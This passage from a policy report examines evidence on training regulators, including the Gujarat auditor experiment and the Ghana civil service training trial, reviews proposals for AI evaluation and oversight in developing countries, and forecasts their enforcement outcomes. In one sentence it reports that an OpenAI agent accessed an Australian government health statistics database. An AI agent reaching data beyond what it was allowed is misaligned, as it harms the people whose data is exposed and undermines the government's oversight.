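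Governments were more committed to the training where they had borrowed to pay for it. The evaluators rated commitment high in 16 of 20 programmes in Mexico and Tunisia, which used loans, but in only three of nine in Bangladesh and Burkina Faso, which received grants. Mexico and Tunisia are also richer and have stronger governments, so the loans may not explain the difference. Still, a government that pays nothing for a course has less reason to insist that it be useful, and most of the data protection and cybercrime help described earlier came as grants.

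None of this shows what the trainees would have done without the courses, which was McKenzie's objection to the Bank's telecom evaluation. Experiments can show this because they assign a change at random and leave a comparable group alone.

### More inspections in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has strict pollution laws and heavy pollution. Its regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and relies on its own inspections and yearly reports from private auditors. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the rate of inspections at some plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random.

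The plants that received extra visits complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's usual inspections work better because it chooses which plants to visit. When it made its own choices, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten visits. They used the experiment to model these choices, and their simulations suggest that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

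So the regulator already knew roughly where to look, and a donor that paid for more visits but fixed the list in advance would have wasted that skill. The result also shows a drawback of the narrow, rigid powers that some economists recommend for weak regulators. They restrain officials who act in bad faith, but they can also stop honest ones from concentrating on the worst offenders.

The regulator still had poor information, and the researchers found that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The knowledge it lacked comes more from instruments and honest reports than from courses.

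### Auditors with a reason to tell the truth

The private auditors should have supplied some of that knowledge. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Every audit team must include members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and renew its certificate every two years. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor, and could buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements.

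The experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
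- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

At plants under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that the plant met the legal standard. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

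Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Comparing each auditor's reports across the two systems gave the same result, so a difference in skill cannot explain it. These auditors knew how to measure pollution and reported it honestly when they had an incentive to. This is the strongest evidence in the section that incentives hold enforcement back.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. The higher fee may have helped simply by covering the cost of the work. The reform also depended on a regulator that used the reports. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it often penalised violators when it had evidence. An authority that has never issued an order would gain much less from truthful audits.

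### Six hours of training in Ghana

Ghana's experiment tested training directly. Its civil servants normally take a two-week course every three to five years, and almost all attend because they must complete it to qualify for a promotion interview. Officials had criticised the course as too theoretical. *Training for Productivity*, the trial's registration (Rasul, Rogger and Williams 2017), describes replacing part of it with three two-hour sessions on finding problems in one's own office and planning how to solve them. The researchers planned to include the new sessions in a randomly chosen half of the year's courses, with about 700 officials attending in total.

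Both groups took a course and had the same pay and promotion rules, so only the course content differed. Azulai, Rasul and colleagues found in *Can training improve organisational culture?* that the new sessions improved both working culture and performance six to 18 months later. According to the World Bank's *Evidence Based Training for Civil Servants*, participants became more productive, followed better procedures when handling government files and were more likely to finish team tasks.

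Six hours of practical teaching changed how officials worked, which counts against the strongest version of the incentive argument, that training achieves little until pay and politics change. The ordinary civil service training centre ran the training, so it is easier to repeat than a project run by visiting experts.

The researchers also brought together whole divisions, the units in which officials work, for a one-day session on the same themes. Azulai and colleagues found that the session had no effect on culture or performance. Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, explain that junior staff in these offices felt unable to raise new ideas, and that the divisions' plans reflected the same hierarchy. The divisions proposed expensive reforms of the entire civil service instead of small improvements they could make themselves.

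Management also affects whether officials want to learn. *Evidence to Build Leaders and Coalitions for Reforms* (Rogger 2025) describes an experiment in Ethiopia in which public servants' willingness to invest in training varied a lot with how well they thought they were managed, but barely with the type of training offered.

### Help for new competition agencies

Competition agencies are the closest match to the regulators in earlier sections. They are often new, apply laws modelled on foreign ones, and have to investigate companies richer than they are. Nigeria's competition regulator imposed the $220 million penalty on Meta.

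Competition agencies have also received a lot of help. In the early 1990s the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which share enforcement of American competition law, began training staff in Central and Eastern European countries in law, economics and investigative techniques. The two US agencies report that the number of countries with competition laws and agencies has since grown from about two dozen to well over 100. Like the Council of Europe's count of cybercrime laws, that number includes countries that would have acted anyway, and it does not measure how many cases the agencies bring.

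Sokol and Stiegert (2010), in *Exporting Knowledge Through Technical Assistance and Capacity Building*, found that quantitative analysis of what such assistance achieved was "limited at best", despite the time and money donors had spent on it. They focused on long-term advisers, whom they considered particularly important. An adviser who stays can work on an agency's real cases, which avoids the irrelevant content and lack of support after the course that the World Bank's evaluators found. But an adviser can also end up doing the agency's work, and its record will then look better until the adviser leaves.

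The International Competition Network (2018), a forum for competition agencies, surveyed recent technical assistance projects to learn which kinds suited agencies at different stages of development. A project described in CUTS's *Assessing the efficiency of competition agencies and related technical assistance programs* set out to measure how efficiently agencies turn staff and money into work, and whether outside help improves this. Measuring efficiency gets closer to results than asking officials whether they valued a course, though donors' choice of which agencies to help could still bias the findings.

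A better test would be to decide at random which agencies get a long-term adviser first. Suppose 20 agencies received one immediately and 20 waited three years. Even if advisers raised the share of agencies issuing a first sanction in that time from 20% to 50%, a very large effect, an experiment with so few agencies would detect it only about half the time. To learn much, donors would have to pool their programmes or count smaller steps, such as completed investigations.

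### Applying the results to technology regulators

The lesson from Gujarat about auditors applies most directly to data protection. Kenya's ODPC missed its target for inspecting private organisations because some companies could not afford the accredited auditors. If companies choose and pay these auditors, they can also look for a lenient one. ODPC could instead assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund to which large companies contribute more, and repeat some audits.

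Repeating an audit of personal data would be harder than measuring the same wastewater a week or two later, because a company can change its records or settings overnight. Some checks are still easy. For example, an investigator can install a lending app and see whether it copies the phone's contacts, without asking the lender anything.

The threat behind the audit may not apply to foreign platforms, because an accurate report on a company's conduct is less useful to a regulator that can't enforce penalties against the company.

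The Ghana trial's results apply mainly to work that officials control, such as keeping good files and finishing tasks. Technology regulators need those skills, and better procedure might have saved ODPC's award against the Nutrihealth clinic. But the civil servants in the trial did not have to confront a company's lawyers or a hostile minister, so it provides no evidence that six hours of training would make an official more willing to fine a ministry.

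Training is most likely to help when an agency already wants to act but its cases fail for technical reasons. If an agency has the skills but brings no cases, funders should first look at who appoints its head, who pays for its lawyers and what happens to investigators who anger powerful people. The Council of Europe's evaluators similarly concluded that projects helped bring about new cybercrime laws but could not produce them alone.

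### Trained staff leave

Even useful training stops benefiting an agency when the trained staff leave. The World Bank's evaluators warned that training can weaken an organisation by making its best staff more attractive to other employers. The country loses less, since a former investigator may help a bank obey the law, but the regulator still has to train replacements.

If 20% of staff leave each year, about 33% of those who took a course will remain after five years. That would be two of the six investigators in the invented country of Tavara. If only about half of trainees change how they work, as the World Bank's survey suggests, one investigator would still be using what the course taught.

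The delay between training and enforcement made this worse for the model-law programmes. ITU's projects had trained officials by 2013, but the median African country they helped with data protection didn't have a working authority until more than ten years later. If officials left at the same rate, only 11% of those trained would still have been in their jobs when the authority opened. If 10% left each year, 35% would have remained. Programmes could avoid much of this waste by withholding training money until a government has appointed a commissioner and hired staff.

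In Ghana, the training sessions that failed were the ones for whole teams, even though teaching colleagues together might seem to help them carry on when one of them leaves. The World Bank's evaluators suggested paying trained staff more or building up a local institution to keep training newcomers. Solomon Islands' telecom commission, which could set its own salaries, shows that higher pay can work.

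Every official returns to Ghana's training centre every few years. Tavara is too small to run its own centre. At 20% turnover, it would need to train only one or two new investigators a year, so sending them to a regular course in a larger neighbouring country would suit it better than another visit from a team of experts.

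## What is proposed for AI evaluation and oversight

A proposed $3 billion UN fund for AI would be far larger than any of the data protection, telecom or cybercrime programmes described earlier. But this fund and most of the other proposals would mainly give poorer countries computers, data and people who can build with AI. They would spend little on evaluators, who test AI systems, or on supervisors, who make companies act on the results.

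### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a global fund to bring every country up to a minimum level of AI capacity. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) turned this into a plan, with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion. Secretary-General António Guterres now wants the higher amount. In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, he says this is less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue.

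The plan sorts countries into five tiers by their AI capacity. Those in the lowest tier have few experts, weak infrastructure and no working AI strategy. The fund would help them move up one tier in two to four years. A country in the next tier typically has a strategy, some university computers and a few trial projects in fields such as health or farming, but its AI rules may still be fragmented. A country could therefore meet the fund's goal even if nobody in its government can test an AI system.

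Most recipients would come from the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable because they are poor, landlocked or small islands. An equal split would give each of them between $11 million and $33 million. HIPCAR, the Caribbean model-law project, spent about $200,000 per country.

The plan mentions strengthening governments' ability to regulate AI, but gives no amount for it. It lists six things a country needs: skills, computing power, data, AI models, a national strategy and international cooperation. Training for regulators would probably come under skills and strategy. If the fund divided its money evenly among the six and spent a quarter of the skills and strategy money on regulators, they would get about 8% of the total. Computing power costs much more than training courses, so 2% may be more realistic.

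Both percentages are guesses, but even 2% of $3 billion would be $60 million, roughly the combined budget of the Council of Europe's nine cybercrime projects from 2018 to 2021. That would be about $650,000 for each of the 92 countries, three times HIPCAR's spending. If donors fill the fund, lack of money probably won't stop it from training supervisors.

The UN suggests paying some grants only when a country reaches agreed milestones, which resembles the Cash on Delivery idea. The effect on enforcement would depend on the milestones. Under a related scheme, lenders would cancel debt in return for spending on AI. The plan's example milestones for that scheme are a minimum amount of computing power, a set number of trained professionals and a national AI strategy. Tavara, the invented country, could reach all three and still have nobody willing to act against a company. A milestone closer to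 enforcement would be a published test of an AI system used in the country, or an order that an organisation obeyed.

The plan also relies on a weak measure of success. It praises a course for policymakers run by GIZ, Germany's development agency, because over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A single official can't implement a national strategy, so the figure probably means that the graduates' governments adopted one. They might have done so without the course, since governments that send officials on such courses are often already working on a strategy, and 41% of UN members had one in 2024.

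It is unclear who would pay for the fund. One suggestion is that large technology companies contribute between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would require $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions, and the companies could refuse. No pledges to the fund appear to have been announced. The UN warns that other AI funds have been announced without a clear source of money, and it lists a $60 billion fund for Africa among recent announcements. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) called for financing and measurable progress to back up governments' commitments. Guterres, the fund's main advocate, leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

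### Networks and institutes

A UN-supported network of training and research centres has got further than the fund. It opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with nearly 30 centres and organisations from 19 countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026). Two weeks later, Guterres put the number of countries at over 20, according to Inter Press Service's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). Institutions from Kenya, Senegal, Ethiopia and Guinea signed the network's founding document, as did others from countries such as China, India, Brazil and Germany.

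Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) lists the network's tasks as training, open computing infrastructure and sharing knowledge. The network has published no budget, and the UN expected such centres to share in-kind contributions from universities, companies and governments. Some of the training may reach supervisors, because a founding member at Fudan University in Shanghai has already taught officials from developing countries about AI ethics and security. Such a course can explain risks but is unlikely to teach supervisors how to investigate a company.

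China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Ten of its 29 founding members are African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Under its founding agreement, it should make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). How much it will spend on supervision is unknown.

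UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has worked more directly with supervisors. In a project funded by the European Commission, it and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure helped European regulators prepare to supervise AI. Those regulators already had staff and budgets, so the project is weak evidence of what similar help would do in Lesotho or Zambia. UNESCO has also published a guide to red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails), which is useful to regulators whose staff have time to follow it.

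Several rich countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 paper by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, notes that Kenya is the only developing country in the institutes' international network. The network's most practical help so far has been joint testing, and it has no known fund for training evaluators elsewhere. Researchers have also proposed AI safety institutes for Africa, but none is known to have a budget.

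The table shows how little of this is specifically for evaluators and supervisors.

| Proposal and sponsor | Money | Recipients | Status in late 2026 | Help for evaluators and supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI (UN Secretary-General) | $3 billion sought | Mostly the 92 vulnerable states | No known pledges | Some training for officials, perhaps 2–8% of spending |
| Global network of centres (UN-supported) | No published budget | Developing countries | Launched July 2026 | Some courses on ethics and security |
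| World AI Cooperation Organization (China) | Unknown | Unclear | 29 countries signed in July 2026 | Unknown |
| African AI safety institutes (researchers) | No known budget | African governments | Proposed | Their main purpose |
| Joint testing (international network of AI institutes) | Members' own budgets | Members, including Kenya | Ten-language exercise held in 2025 | Practice in running tests |

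On a smaller scale, the UN's technology office opened a laboratory in Valencia in 2026 to help countries put AI rules into practice, and agreed to work with the African Telecommunications Union on AI capacity (UN ODET's *News and Resources*). The telecom union may be a useful partner because its members already know how to inspect companies and hold licence hearings.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November asked for stronger institutions in developing countries and for regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, but named no sums. Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. The next UN meeting on AI governance is in New York in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's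 *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

The United States is likely to resist anything that looks like a global regulator. In September a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). That position is compatible with funding courses and computers, but it makes a treaty with published reviews of each country's practice seem less likely.

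### What the Partnership on AI asks for

Dias's paper is about "AI assurance", the work of finding out whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others. Dias interviewed 20 people who do this work in Asia, Latin America and Africa. They came from civil society, universities and testing firms rather than regulators, so the paper is better evidence about how hard testing is than about why a government might ignore the results.

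The paper's main criticism is that rich countries design most tests for their own languages and problems. For example, a widely used American set of bias questions covers race, age and religion but not caste. To adapt it for India, testers checked each question template by hand and added new ones. They translated the questions into seven languages, had people verify the translations, and developed new ways of scoring the answers before they could run a test.

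Governments in developing countries also have little to spend. By Dias's figures, India initially set aside about $2 million for work on AI trust and safety, and Brazil about $7 million. In 2025, the AI safety institutes of the United States received $82 million, Britain's $65 million, the EU's $51 million and Canada's $36.5 million. India and Brazil's combined funding was less than 4% of the total for those four.

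Dias asks governments to begin by listing the AI risks that matter in their own country, then choose suitable tests, train people, set criteria and work with other countries. Dias also argues that the UN fund should make testing a core part of its work, and that AI companies should give outside testers access to their models and documents. Finally, Dias wants a worldwide network of testers, companies and governments. These proposals are sensible, but none would give a company a reason to obey a regulator.

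Where technical tests are too expensive, Dias suggests checking how organisations manage AI, for example against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This is cheap but could easily lead to mimicry, because a company can have perfect procedures and not follow them. Dias also thinks private testers will have to do much of the work, under government supervision. Given the problems with Gujarat's pollution auditors, any government that relies on private AI testers should settle who picks and pays them before it spends money on training them.

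### Developers abroad and users at home

A developer with no assets in a country can lose only its sales there. Suppose 5% of Tavara's two million people pay a foreign company $5 a month for a chatbot. The company's sales there are $6 million a year. If Tavara's regulator orders a change that would cost $10 million, the company will probably leave or ignore the order. The regulator of a larger market, or the regulators of several small ones acting together, would have more influence.

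Even gathering evidence can be difficult. A US law stops companies from giving the content of people's messages to foreign authorities unless the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the United States. Governments may also fear retaliation. The EU faced threats of tariffs over its AI law, and Dias doubts that most developing countries could withstand such pressure.

All of this makes enforcement against developers harder than it was against phone companies. But many harms involve an organisation that uses someone else's model, such as a bank that screens loan applicants or a ministry that checks benefit claims. A regulator can find that organisation's office as easily as a phone company's. Enforcement against these local organisations should be about as hard as it is in data protection.

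Some developers also let anyone download their models and run them without the company's involvement. A regulator cannot recall those copies by issuing an order to the developer, but it can download the model and test it without asking permission.

### Access and computing power

Testing a public chatbot can be easier than inspecting a company's data protection. An inspector needs the company's cooperation to see its customer records, but can question a chatbot as any customer would and repeat the questions in front of a judge. The company may change the chatbot before then, so the inspector must save every answer and note the date.

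Ordinary tests also cost less than discussions of computing power suggest. Stanford researchers tested 30 language models on 42 kinds of task. They paid $38,001 in fees to use the commercial models, about 0.6% of the yearly budget of Kenya's ODPC. The other models needed about 19,500 hours of GPU time, which eight GPUs running continuously would complete in about 100 days.

To test a model for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a power grid, evaluators may need a version without its usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply. They may also have to let the model work on a task for hours. A regulator in a small country has little chance of getting such access alone. The need for access makes enforcement much harder for the most serious risks, but evidence about everyday products may be easier to collect than in older areas of regulation.

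A country's data protection law can also hinder AI evaluation. Laws in Kenya and elsewhere in the region left AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, no simpler way to test AI systems for safety than costly methods that keep data on local devices. Its experience suggests that governments should check whether their privacy laws allow such testing before they create an AI evaluator.

### Harms that nobody reports

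Many of the Kenyan data regulator's cases came from borrowers' complaints, but AI can harm people without their knowing. Suppose a bank's software rejects 40% of applicants from one group and 46% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. No single applicant can see the difference, so nobody complains. A regulator that sent the software 2,000 matched test applications from each group would almost certainly detect the difference.

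In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, had accessed a government health statistics database. A country with fewer technicians might not notice a similar intrusion. At the Barbados summit Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, which would help such countries know where to look.

The lack of complainants makes enforcement harder, and training in handling complaints would do little to fix this. The regulator needs the power and budget to investigate on its own initiative, which even Kenya's fairly active ODPC rarely does. Some AI harms produce angry victims, such as people who find fake sexual images of themselves online, and a new AI supervisor would probably start with those cases.

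### No licence to withdraw

In most countries an AI developer needs no licence, so regulators cannot revoke one or collect licence fees, as telecom regulators can. This makes enforcement against developers harder.

Organisations that use AI often do have licences, though. A central bank can tell a bank to stop using a faulty credit model, and a health ministry can tell a hospital to stop using a faulty AI tool. Sector regulators may therefore be able to act on AI sooner than a new AI agency could. Without a new law, a government can also refuse to buy a system that fails a test.

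Governments can also order internet providers to block a chatbot. That may be the only effective measure against a foreign company that ignores the regulator, but it is easy to misuse. A minister who dislikes what a chatbot tells people about a corruption case could have it blocked as unsafe. The cases against journalists in Nigeria and the Philippines are a good reason to require a judge's approval and a published test before anyone blocks a service.

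### Pay

People who can test AI models can earn much more in industry, often in another country. Dias describes a steady loss of skilled people to richer countries. This makes enforcement harder than in telecoms, where fewer employers competed for a regulator's engineers.

Software can do some of the work of the missing staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the AI company Anthropic offer free programs that automate parts of AI testing. In another field, fisheries, AI monitoring helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing, according to Inter Press Service. But a person must still choose the test, explain it to a court and defend it against a company's lawyers. A small state might do better to train people who can read and use test results than to compete for people who can produce them.

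### Acting on another country's tests

A small state may not need to run many tests itself. For example, an institute in Singapore might publish a finding that a certain model reveals private data when someone phrases a request in a particular way. If a bank in Tavara used that model to answer customers, Tavara's central bank could check the bank's system for the same fault and, if the fault is there, order the bank to fix the system or switch it off. The central bank would need only one official who understands the report, and would not have to deal with the developer.

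Sharing also spreads the cost. If 20 countries split the $38,001 that Stanford's researchers paid in fees, each would pay about $1,900. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes shared scientific capacity and a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. Sharing is AI oversight's greatest advantage over data protection, where a Zambian regulator learns almost nothing about a Zambian school from an investigation of a Kenyan one.

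The international network's multilingual exercise in 2025 shows that countries can work this way. Agencies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They tested for five kinds of problem, such as privacy breaches and help with violent crime. They found that safeguards worked less well in languages other than English, and that machine translation of the test material was not good enough.

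Those findings are a strong argument for shared testing, because no single agency is likely to have speakers of all ten languages. They also show its main weakness, which is that a model that passes in English may fail in Sesotho, so Lesotho could not safely rely on a pass in English. A reported failure is more useful, because anyone can check it locally in an afternoon.

Results for a model may also not apply to a product built on it, because the organisation using the model adds its own instructions, data and filters. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 testing firms. One lesson was that the acceptable error rate depends heavily on the use. An error that is tolerable in a customer service chatbot might kill someone in a clinic. Tavara's central bank therefore has to check the bank's own system rather than quote the Singapore report.

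There are also legal obstacles. Tavara's courts would have to accept foreign test results as evidence, and a developer that gives an institute private access may insist that the results stay confidential. A programme could cheaply help with the first obstacle by drafting a clause that lets regulators rely on tests by named foreign bodies. Model laws have usually supplied that kind of text well.

Shared testing reduces the skill a regulator needs, but it doesn't help one that is afraid to offend a minister. No regulator in a low-capacity state appears to have issued an order based on another country's AI test. If shared testing works as its supporters hope, such orders should appear within a few years in countries that have never had an AI institute.

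### Regulators that already have AI duties

Data protection authorities are taking on AI before most governments create an AI agency. IAPP found that 35 of the 39 African data protection laws it counted gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machines, and 32 required organisations to use data fairly. An authority with either rule can already act against an unfair loan model.

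Several data protection authorities have used their existing powers to restrict biometric systems. Morocco's authority imposed a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and later extended it to the end of 2020. In 2023 Senegal's authority refused a company permission to monitor its employees with facial recognition, and Kenya's suspended Worldcoin's iris scans. Only the Worldcoin suspension clearly counts as enforcement, because the other decisions restricted a practice in advance rather than responding to a breach.

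Mauritius issued a guide to health data and AI in 2020, and Côte d'Ivoire's authority began a study of AI and other new technologies in 2024. Such work is useful preparation, but the record in data protection suggests that an authority can issue guidance for years without starting a case.

Brazil's proposed AI law would also give AI duties to existing sector regulators and let them approve professional testers. Dias does not describe any extra funding for this.

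No African data protection authority is known to have a separate budget for AI. IAPP describes authorities that lack both money and staff with AI skills, and Mauritius's authority complained that a funding cut had left it unable to hire properly. Britain's AI institute received nearly ten times the whole budget of Kenya's ODPC. Spending 5% of ODPC's budget on AI would provide about $335,000 a year, enough for a few evaluators and some tests. But that is almost two-thirds of what ODPC now spends on investigations and lawyers, so without new funding, AI work would probably take money from other cases.

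Senegal's refusal suggests that requiring permission in advance is a cheaper approach. Its authority could stop the facial recognition system before anyone used it because the company had to apply first. Some other African data protection laws have similar rules, and Angola fined Africell for failing to get such an authorisation. For the riskiest uses of AI, this requirement would work much like a licence. The applicant would have to explain the system and could be made to pay for an independent test, and the regulator would not have to wait for a victim to complain.

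## An estimate for AI oversight programmes

Suppose 20 low-capacity states join an AI oversight programme in 2027 and receive what ITU's projects offered: a model law, visiting advisers and some training. Based on the record so far, probably none of them would issue a binding order against a rule-breaker by 2032, and one or two would by 2037. Outside monitoring and a protected budget might raise the 2037 figure to about four, but the size of that increase is a judgement.

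### Starting from past cases

People usually forecast a programme's results from its plan. A planner might allow a year each for drafting, parliament and hiring, and so expect the first cases in year four. But the plan leaves out the elections, budget cuts and changes of minister that nobody can predict individually and that nearly always delay something.

The reference class method instead starts with a set of past cases similar to the new one (the reference class). The forecaster works out how often those cases succeeded, takes that rate as the starting forecast, and changes it only for differences they can name. A consultant who knows the minister in Tavara, the invented country, may feel sure that a law will pass within two years. If only one of eight similar countries had a law after five years, the consultant has to explain what makes Tavara different.

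The method's weak point is the choice of cases. Telecom regulators would give a more hopeful forecast, but data protection is a closer match for AI because its regulators also supervise thousands of organisations and hear little about hidden harms. ITU's group also includes every country that got the help, whereas a list of well-known enforcers, such as Kenya and Nigeria, would leave out the failures.

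### Eight countries with a known record

Newer information about Liberia and Jamaica changes the counts for the twelve countries that ITU helped with data protection laws. Liberia's telecommunications minister announced in August 2026 that the president had signed a Data Protection Act, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). ITU had scored the country's draft at 75% almost 13 years earlier. Six of the seven African countries (86%) now have a law, which closes the gap with the rest of the continent. No Liberian data protection authority is known to be operating yet. An opinion article, allAfrica's *Liberia Has a Data Protection Law. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), lists what is still missing, including guidance for organisations, trained staff and a way to handle complaints.

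Jamaica passed its Act in June 2020 and set up an information commissioner's office in December 2021 (Office of the Prime Minister, *The Office of the Information Commissioner*). In July 2026 the office told a parliamentary committee that it needed another two years before it could fully enforce the Act. *Data defence delay* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) attributes the delay to staff shortages, technology gaps and training needs. This fits the view that lack of skill and time holds regulators back, but the office also had a reason to mention what it lacked, because the committee examines public spending. Jamaica has no known binding order, which puts it at step three of the enforcement ladder.

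The record is therefore known for eight of the twelve countries and still unknown for the other four, all in the Caribbean. Seven of the eight have a law, five of those have a working authority, and one of those five, Tanzania, has issued a binding order.

### The calculation

A country has to pass a law and staff an authority before it can issue an order, so the chance of a first order is the product of three chances:

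chance of an order = chance of a law × chance of a staffed authority, given a law × chance of an order, given an authority

With the raw counts, this is 7/8 × 5/7 × 1/5 = 1/8, which matches the direct count of one country, Tanzania, out of eight. The separate factors are useful because a programme can affect one without affecting the others. For example, parliaments may pass AI laws faster than data protection laws, but regulators may find AI cases harder to bring.

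Raw shares are unreliable with so few cases. If none of four authorities had issued an order, the forecast from the raw share would be 0% for any other authority. A better estimate for *k* successes in *n* countries is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure and so never gives 0% or 100%. It is the expected success rate given the evidence, if every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand.

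The rule gives (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80%, for a law, 6/9, or 67%, for an authority, and 2/7, or 29%, for an order. Their product is 15%, or three countries in 20. Under the same assumptions, the true rate has an 80% chance of lying between about 4% and 29%. Between zero and six of the 20 countries would then issue an order.

The last factor agrees fairly well with the wider African record, in which at least 18% of authorities have issued a binding sanction.

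### Twenty countries from 2027

The figure of three in 20 is for 13 years after the help, so it is a forecast for 2040. The forecasts for 2032 and 2037 are based on where the eight countries stood in October 2018 and October 2023, five and ten years after ITU's completion scores of October 2013.

| Time since the help | Law | Authority, given a law | Order, given an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (October 2018) | 1 of 8 | 0 of 1 | No cases |
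| 10 years (October 2023) | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| 13 years (late 2026) | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 |

In October 2018 Lesotho had a data protection law, but Rwanda, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Tanzania and Jamaica did not. Five years later all five had one, and all except Zambia had a data protection authority. Tanzania's president did not launch its commission until April 2024, but Sakwa K (2024) reports that it began operating on 1 May 2023 and spent four days that year learning from its counterpart in Kenya.

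The five-year row has no authorities that can be used to estimate the chance of an order, so the rule gives 50%. That is too high, because a new authority is unlikely to have done more than one that is several years older. The forecast for 2032 therefore uses the ten-year figure of one in six.

The table below shows how many of the 20 countries would have reached each step or gone beyond it. The last two columns count the four Caribbean countries whose progress is unknown, first as if they had done nothing and then as if each had issued an order.

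| Step reached | Expected number | 80% range | If the four did nothing | If all four had issued orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, by 2032 | 4 | 1–8 | 3 | 9 |
| Staffed authority, by 2032 | 1.3 | 0–4 | 1 | 6 |
| First binding order, by 2032 | 0.2 | 0–1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Law, by 2037 | 14 | 9–18 | 10 | 16 |
| Staffed authority, by 2037 | 9 | 4–13 | 6 | 12 |
| First binding order, by 2037 | 1.5 | 0–4 | 1 | 6 |

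In 2037, about six of the 20 countries would have no AI law, and five would have a law but nobody to enforce it. Seven would have an authority that had not yet punished anyone, and one or two would have issued an order. There is about a 40% chance that none of the 20 would have issued one.

The table combines laws passed and laws in force in one row because the African countries that legislated generally brought their laws into force within about six months. It omits paid sanctions and repeated sanctions against powerful targets because no country in the group is known to have reached either step. The number of countries that reach either step by 2037 can't exceed the number with a first order.

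The last column is almost certainly too generous for 2032. It assumes that all four countries had issued orders by October 2018, but Jamaica, the one Caribbean country with a known record, had not passed its law by then.

Unpublished orders also make the forecast uncertain. If just one of the four authorities operating in October 2023 had issued such an order, the forecast for 2037 would double to about three countries. That is unlikely, because the regulators in Rwanda, Zimbabwe and Jamaica were still preparing to enforce.

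The 80% ranges are also too narrow, because they treat each country as independent of the others. Countries often legislate at about the same time, as four of the African ones did after the GDPR. A similar push on AI could move most of the 20 countries at once, and without one most of them might stay where they are.

Finally, the calculation favours the programme by treating the help as complete in the year the 20 countries join, even though ITU's projects took about five years.

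### Adding monitoring and a protected budget

In the second case the 20 countries get the same help, but independent experts also visit each country every few years and publish a review of what its regulator has done. An outside fund also pays the regulator's running costs for ten years, under terms that stop ministers from cutting the money.

The published reviews of anti-trafficking work and the donor-funded telecom regulator in Solomon Islands support these additions, though neither proves that they cause enforcement.

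The size of the uplift is a judgement. Suppose the additions raise the ten-year chance of a staffed authority from 63% to 80%, and the chance that such an authority issues an order from 17% to 40%. The chance of a law stays at 70%, since money for a regulator does little to help a bill pass. Multiplying the three chances gives 22%, or about 4.5 countries in 20, which is three times the figure for help alone.

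The 40% figure is more than double the share of African authorities known to have issued a sanction. It assumes that secure funding makes a large difference, as Kenya's record suggests, but that a minister, a court or a commissioner would still prevent most funded regulators from bringing a first case within ten years. If the additions had only half this effect, the forecast would be about 2.8 countries.

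They would do little by 2032 in any case. Only one country in five would have passed a law by then, so even a 60% chance of an authority and a 30% chance of an order would produce 0.7 orders. To get earlier results, a programme would have to fund regulators that already have legal powers over AI, such as data protection authorities and central banks.

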